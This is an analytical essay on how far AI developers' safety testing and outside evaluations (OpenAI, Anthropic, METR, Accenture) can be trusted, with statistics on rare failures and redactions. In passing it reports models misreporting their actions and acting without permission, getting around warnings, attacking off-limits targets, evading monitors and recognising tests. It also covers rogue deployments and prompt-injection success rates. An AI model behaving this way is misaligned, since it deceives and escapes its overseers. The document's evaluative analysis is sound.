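Suppose two models each fail 10 questions out of 100, with no overlap. On a test made from the 10 questions the old model failed, the old model will score zero and the new one 100%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI says openly that its older models did badly partly for this reason. It also took half of the prompts in the second set from an attacking program that it had not used in Astra's training, and it wrote some of its other tests only after the training had finished. Results on those prompts and tests are better evidence of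 a real improvement.

Anthropic sometimes argues by comparison too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low *alignment risk*, the risk that a model will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, makes a similar comparison with more capable models, but acknowledges that Sonnet 5 posed more alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models.

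The argument is sensible if the earlier judgment was sound, but any mistake in that judgment carries over to the new model. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If those incidents also cast doubt on Fable 5, they weaken the case for Opus 5. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the change, since doing so made its newest model look worse.

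### Rare failures and repeated attempts

A test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more trials. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. For 100 trials, this rate is 2.95%.

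According to the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* failure-free trials. A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

A low failure rate can also become a high chance of failure when users can try many times. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At a failure rate of 3%, it is 95%. A developer could therefore truthfully report 100 tests without a failure, even though someone who made another 100 attempts would very probably succeed.

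OpenAI now takes this into account when reporting some results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, measured how often instructions hidden in material such as web pages could make Astra do something harmful. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and about 45% over 100. The real figure for 100 attempts is probably lower, because some scenarios are much harder than others, and an attack that has failed 15 times in a hard scenario will probably keep failing. A card that gave only the rate per attempt would have made the same model sound far safer.

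The rule of three applies only to the situation the developer tested. In one OpenAI test, models attempted extremely difficult hacking exercises with an easier but off-limits target planted nearby. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted targets and so provides "limited evidence about other tasks". In another OpenAI test, models ran into a warning or a denied request while doing office work. There, Astra did try to get around the obstacle 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

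### Testing under time pressure

Thorough testing delays a product. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental.

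Both explanations have some merit, but neither fully answers the concern. Automated tests can quickly repeat questions that someone has already thought of, while a person may need weeks to notice a new kind of failure. An experimental model can harm people as easily as a finished one if the public can use it.

OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of the release, but the UK's AI Security Institute had too little time to finish examining whether Astra could evade the monitors that watch for misbehaviour. The institute found that the model had abilities that could help it do so, but could not complete the tests in which the model carries out long tasks on its own. That was a serious gap, since OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI printed the institute's statement about the limited time, so readers of the card could at least see the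 gap.

OpenAI added some caveats about its tests of Astra only after launch. Its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of coding work. The summary was not uniformly reassuring, because it also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It also revised the card's version of the summary to mention "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and perhaps behave better as a result. By then, many people had presumably read the first version.

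OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might be Critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had earlier paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

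Competition can affect the standards as well as the schedule. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a provision in OpenAI's framework under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

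### A laboratory study with no clear effect

An uplift study can show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory, which question-and-answer tests can't. Its result may matter commercially, because a developer that could show its model gave novices no real help would have an argument for lighter safeguards. OpenAI, for example, says that further laboratory studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High.

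Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public study of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

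The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Only four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters, but also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the study could not exclude a rise to about 17% with it.

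The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the AI did help somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this combined analysis only after seeing how few people had finished,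 so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, funded the study along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that commented on the design and authorised publication. Employees of six AI companies also helped design or run the study. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and the board had a legitimate reason to review the paper, which might have contained dangerous information.

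The design shows little sign of an attempt to reassure. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the participants began, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. They changed the statistical test and lowered the standard for success in one task, but did both before learning which participants were in which group. Removing the classifiers made it easier to get help from the AI. They also published their code and acknowledged the study's low statistical power.

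A company could still misuse the result by shortening "no significant difference" to "no effect", much as HireVue shortened its auditor's conclusion. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models date from mid-2025, well before Astra. The study is fairly good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence about what a practised user could do with a model from late 2026.

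### When the results cost the developer

A flawed safety test isn't necessarily promotional. AI models change faster than researchers can develop good ways to measure them, and some mistakes make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra got a perfect score on one hacking test, but OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because the model memorised old security flaws during training. Someone who designed tests only to reassure would have avoided this kind of mistake. OpenAI also found that the public grading software for another hacking test was unreliable, and it corrected an error in its own health tests nearly three weeks after the release.

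Tests are also more credible if a bad result has consequences. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, a large part of what customers pay for. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

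OpenAI probably lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than a drug company would lose by abandoning its only promising drug, because it still had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models that same month. The cancellation may also have earned OpenAI some trust after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving. Even so, OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its own tests, which is hard to explain if the tests existed only to reassure people.

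The cancellation also makes the earlier Astra results more credible, because a good score means more on a test that the next model can fail. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and one about reporting its actions. OpenAI had claimed improvements in the same two areas for GPT-6 Astra.

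In 2025, Stein-Perlman did not expect tests of dangerous abilities to affect developers' decisions much. GPT-6.1 Astra is only indirect evidence against that prediction, because the tests it failed measured honesty and restraint rather than dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra is more direct evidence, because OpenAI delayed its release over what the model could do.

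## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders have had only the company's account of what the tests showed. During 2026 the leading AI developers began to give outside evaluators access to some of what they normally keep private, including unreleased models, internal data and the researchers who could explain it. Evaluators with this access can learn far more than those who test only the finished product. But they get it under an agreement with the developer, which affects how much of what they learn reaches anyone else.

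The most important terms of an agreement between an AI company and an outside evaluator are who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, what it may publish, and what happens after a bad finding. An agreement can be strong on some of these and weak on others. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, takes no money from AI companies but still needs a company's permission to enter.

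### METR's pilot at four companies

In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that AI companies use for their own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

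Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes as it works. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after these decisions.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for review and approval, much as OpenAI's 2025 contracts required of its testers. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

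The companies could, however, remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls "a subjective judgment call". Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR says nothing else the companies removed was important to its conclusions. That is probably right, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what is important.

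### How silent exit skews the record

METR also gave each company a *silent exit option*. Until a company had approved some of its private information for the public report, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and nobody outside would know it had taken part. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

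Suppose ten companies join an assessment on these terms, and the evaluator finds serious problems at four of them. Three of the four withdraw after reading their private reports. The evaluator publishes its findings on the other seven, and readers learn that one in seven, or 14%, has serious problems. The report is accurate about those seven companies, but the rate among all ten was 40%.

The distortion depends on which companies withdraw. If only one of the four troubled companies had withdrawn, readers would have seen three troubled companies out of nine, or 33%. If companies had withdrawn for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage, the published share would on average still have been 40%. The record becomes misleading because a company with a bad report has more reason to withdraw.

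Announcing the withdrawals would repair much of the damage. Readers who knew that ten companies had started and three had left could work out that between one and four of the ten had serious problems. That range is wide, but it includes the true number, and readers would also know to ask about the withdrawals.

Nothing suggests that a fifth company left METR's pilot, but readers couldn't have known if one had. This is also a little unfair to companies that never joined, because outsiders can't distinguish them from a company that joined and then withdrew.

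METR had a reasonable excuse for offering the option. No template existed for this kind of assessment, and a nervous company might have refused to join without a way out, and METR would then have learned nothing about it. METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The excuse gets weaker each time METR repeats the exercise. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, and it could remove most of the problem by naming the participants on the first day.

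### The claims METR held back

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies and says this affected the pilot. It offered silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

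The admission may sound worse than it is, because a careful researcher leaves out weak and irrelevant claims anyway. The omissions were biased only if METR would have kept equally weak claims that made a company look good. In that case, a series of small omissions, each defensible on its own, would have made the companies look better than they were. METR gives the working relationship as a reason for its choices, which suggests some bias of this kind, although METR stands by its conclusions and the bias may have been slight.

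A regulator or a customer would want to know which of the four companies was the most careless, but the report did not compare them. The lack of a ranking also made the report less useful for marketing, because no company could advertise that it had come first.

A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was a fair description of early 2026, when each company could withhold its models and METR could withhold only its good opinion. The balance shifted somewhat in the autumn, when Anthropic publicly committed itself to outside assessment and signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These commitments will make it more embarrassing for the company to lose an evaluator.

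Some evidence also suggests that METR could criticise a company and keep its access. In the same month as the pilot report, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report*, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and level of detail of its questions, and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This counts against the idea that any serious criticism ends the relationship, though one company's reaction to one review can't show that METR never softens its criticism.

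### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, from the large consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. They can also observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff.

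Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. This investment is not a fee to Accenture, though Anthropic does pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic is unusually frank about the drawback. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying because neither yet existed.

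Pooled funding would reduce an evaluator's incentive to please a client to win repeat business. If many companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, a company unhappy with its evaluation would still have to pay and would have no say in who evaluated it next.

Even pooled funding would not remove Accenture's other ties to Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group, with a practice dedicated to its Claude models, to help large organisations move from trying out AI to using it throughout their business. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

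If Accenture's evaluators discovered that a new Claude model sometimes deletes a customer's files and then hides the fact, consultants elsewhere in the firm might be trying to persuade a bank to put Claude in charge of its records. An honest report would help the bank, but Accenture might lose that contract and several more like it. Even if the evaluators were honest, their managers might ask for one more check before publishing, and might not ask for one if the evaluators found a small problem in a rival's product.

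Accenture's position also has some advantages. Anthropic says the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations, and people who have seen a model fail in a real office may well think of tests that a laboratory would miss. Accenture is also a Claude customer, so it has some reason to want the model's faults found, though not necessarily published. It is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for survival because it has many other clients.

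A month later Anthropic set out what it looks for in evaluators, including independence. Among other things, an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might qualify if this means that the firm could survive without Anthropic. It is less likely to qualify if it means that the firm would not lose money by saying that Claude is unsafe. The work had barely begun by the end of the year, so it is too early to tell whether Accenture's reports will be lenient. But a reassuring report from Accenture would be weaker evidence than the same report from an evaluator with nothing to sell.

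The publication terms are vaguer than the financial ones. Anthropic said that the evaluators could report incidents and better inform the public about benefits and risks, but also that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without agreed rules, evaluators have to work out each difficult disclosure with the company that pays them.

### METR at Anthropic

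METR's position is almost the reverse of Accenture's. METR relies on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and some government money. It has never accepted funding from an AI company and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it isn't desperate for money. It does accept large amounts of free tokens to use the companies' models. These are valuable, but METR could probably manage without them more easily than without access.

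From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a safety question because a company whose models help to build their successors may reach dangerous abilities sooner than it expects and before its safeguards are ready. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held roughly fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

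Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In the spring pilot, by contrast, it could use each company's strongest internal model.

Anthropic widened METR's access during this study. On 15 October it announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is harder to achieve here than expertise, because other researchers can't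 repeat the analysis without access to the same data.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the page and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

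Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended them on X. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

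This reason is plausible, and it is partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and publishing an account of how to speed up AI research would have worked against that. But an outsider would need the same material to judge whether Anthropic was being careful, and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing number. Anthropic's right to redact covered all non-public information, which is much broader than the right to remove sensitive details that some researchers have recommended for embedded evaluators. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

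In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but that on difficult questions they should, as far as possible, be able to read the evidence and form their own view instead of trusting the evaluator's judgement. Cotra works at METR but wrote this as a personal opinion, about six weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out.

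METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Readers therefore needed more than the first kind of trust, because they had to rely on METR's judgement on the sort of question where honest experts disagree.

Cotra also argues that when evaluators must show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and willing to be tough, so a company finds it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Heavy redaction weakens that check for every evaluator. If METR can publish a conclusion without most of its best evidence, so can a worse evaluator, and readers will find it harder to tell the two apart.

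### How much readers could check

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers could examine only the part of the case based on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

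That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost nothing had changed, to 2.9, which would mean a year's progress now took about four months. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The public evidence is consistent with METR's conclusion but far too imprecise to establish it, and much of the remaining support is redacted.

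In informal polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster Anthropic's most capable internal model made them at their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. A company could have used that number in an advertisement, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also doesn't measure how much the model speeds up research overall, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

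The summary of an Associated Press story, which ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out METR's caveats that the result applied only to well-specified tasks and had a wide range. A simpler version of the result therefore reached the public without anyone at Anthropic needing to exaggerate it, as HireVue had exaggerated its audit.

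### A threshold that may have been crossed

On the same day, METR published a companion piece about Anthropic's August Risk Report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's *early warning threshold*, a level of ability the company had set in advance as a sign of growing danger.

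METR could say this with some authority because it had read a private version of the Risk Report. Brinsa compares that version with the public one, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

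Anthropic's public sentence is partly defensible, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and the sentence matched its best guess. But a reader who saw only that sentence could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold. If the threshold is a doubling, as the wording suggests, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and Anthropic should have told the public that it wasn't sure which side it was on.

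The gap between the two versions is the best argument for letting outsiders in, because nobody who read only the public report could have discovered it. Without METR's access, readers would have had another accurate but slightly soothing sentence in a company document, and no way to know what it left out. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the disagreement is also a good sign, since a company free to withhold any non-public information could have removed the figure of 1.97.

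The timing was worse, because METR's review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. An early warning is useful because it leaves time to act, and waiting almost four months for a correction uses up much of that time, especially if models are improving twice as fast as before.

### What follows a bad finding

METR's main power over a company is publicity. When it disagrees with Anthropic about a threshold, it can publish the disagreement, but Anthropic then decides what to do. By contrast, the ethics board that rejected STEPS, the Neurontin trial, could keep that trial out of its own institution. Anthropic says that it is responsible for the safety of its models, and that embedded evaluators help verify that safety but don't reduce its responsibility.

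| | METR's four-company pilot | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Companies volunteered and could leave unseen | Anthropic's choice | Anthropic's choice |
| Payment | Donations, with free tokens | Anthropic | Donations, with free tokens |
| Access | Strongest internal models and private information | Comparable to an employee's | Records and interviews; employee-like for six staff from October |
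| Publication | No company approval; redactions often unmarked | No agreed standard | No control over conclusions; broad redaction right that METR may disclose |
| Consequences | Publicity | Anthropic decides | Publicity; Anthropic decides |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of the three overall, mainly because of who pays and because METR can say when something is missing. Readers of the November assessment know to give it less weight because some evidence is hidden, but readers of the pilot report couldn't know about its smaller redactions. Accenture may well see more than METR did in the pilot, but that won't help the public much unless Accenture can publish what it sees and is willing to upset a business partner.

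These evaluations share a weakness in how evaluators are selected. In each case the developer could have said no, and it might never invite an evaluator known for being unreasonable, or merely for being thorough.

### OpenAI and the use of several evaluators

METR's work with OpenAI in 2026 also produced findings that a company would not choose to advertise. METR investigated the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and published a report in August. Cotra, who considers it a fairly good example of openness, says that METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code, and that for a careful reader "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic were much less able to interpret the findings for themselves. This difference may be due more to the subject than to the company, since the facts of a past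 incident are usually less valuable to competitors than the reasons for a laboratory's speed.

In October, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They reported several new vulnerabilities. A company that vetted testers' reports only to protect its image would have been tempted to block this one.

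In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors. By then Anthropic was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, the biological risk non-profit, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Whether using several evaluators is safer than relying on one depends on how the company divides the work.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of four evaluators would have a 60% chance of finding it if they looked for it. If all four look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. If the company gives each evaluator a different subject, only one will examine the area containing the flaw, and the chance falls to 60%. If the evaluators differ in skill, a company that assigns the subjects itself could give the most sensitive one to the weakest evaluator. If that evaluator had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, it would probably go undetected,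 yet the company could truthfully announce that four independent organisations had examined its model.

Dividing the work makes sense, because a specialist in viruses shouldn't spend time on computer security. A company can keep that benefit and lose less of the protection by having a second evaluator recheck the areas where a mistake would be worst, and by letting the evaluators choose some of the questions. The public would learn less from four evaluators who each need approval before publishing than from one who can publish without it.

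## Warnings that also advertise: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers also publicise their models' dangers, and critics often call these warnings advertisements.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to sell. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) calls this kind of self-criticism "criti-hype" and complains that journalists repeat it without asking for evidence.

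The argument has four premises:

1. A maker's warning about its own product draws more attention than ordinary praise.
2. The warning implies that the product is powerful, because a weak product couldn't do the harm.
3. Outsiders can't check the claim, often because the company is withholding the product on safety grounds.
4. The company gains customers, investors or influence.

The first, second and fourth premises don't establish the critics' conclusion that the company gave the warning for its own gain, because a sincere and accurate warning would have the same effects. The third premise matters more, since a company takes little risk in exaggerating something nobody can test. The second premise also fails for some dangers. For example, a warning that a chatbot gives bad medical advice doesn't advertise the chatbot, because the danger comes from its incompetence.

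A developer's claims about a particular model are easier to test than a forecast of extinction, which nobody can test in time to settle an argument about marketing. OpenAI made such claims about GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic made them about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI, then a non-profit, had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, abuse and spam, or to impersonate others online.

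In the announcement, OpenAI was fairly modest about both the model and its decision to withhold it. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It also disclosed that it had picked the sample texts by hand, that getting a good one usually took a few tries, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

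VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, was among those who called GPT-2's release a publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the theory behind the charge, which is that OpenAI knew news outlets prefer stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get more coverage and make its safety work look more valuable.

The best evidence for this theory is who got early access to the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had it but no researcher he knew of did. EFF, a digital rights group, cites a resulting headline, "Brace for the robot apocalypse." Fear of misuse would explain withholding the model from everyone, or showing it only to people who could assess the risk, but it doesn't explain showing it to reporters first.

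The publicity around GPT-2 has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI said it wanted a public debate about when to publish risky research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers saw the publicity as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy were mostly pleased that somebody had raised the question. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start producing them.

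OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 scored by the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

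The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the warning was overblown, because the public did not have the full model during those nine months. The credibility scores are more useful, and suggest that by November, withholding the last version was preventing very little. On the whole, OpenAI identified a plausible danger and described it cautiously, but publicised it in a way that was likely to produce much less cautious headlines.

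### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the much bolder claim that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

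Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

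Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement with a similar warning had leaked by accident two weeks earlier. The draft was a blog post meant for the public, unlike Merck's memos, so it is weak evidence of what staff thought in private.

### The charge of marketing

Many of the critics doubted that Mythos was special. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the alarm mostly hype and considered many smaller models just as capable (*Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun also thought smaller, cheaper models could probably do the same, and dismissed the reaction as "BS from self-delusion", NewsX reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, though he conceded that some of the concerns were real (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based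 marketing to promote Mythos*). OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and had faced the same charge over GPT-2.

Newport reports in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Newport calls this solid incremental progress and adds that it is hard to judge a model that Anthropic keeps private.

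The same scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Small gains in reliability can matter a lot in an attack with many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each must succeed, and the attacker can't retry. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9³²) if each step is 90% reliable, and about 27% of the time if each is 96% reliable. A modest improvement on single tasks could therefore mean a large increase in danger, but finding out requires testing whole attacks.

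### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute ran such a test. Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos but did not design the questions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same exercises.

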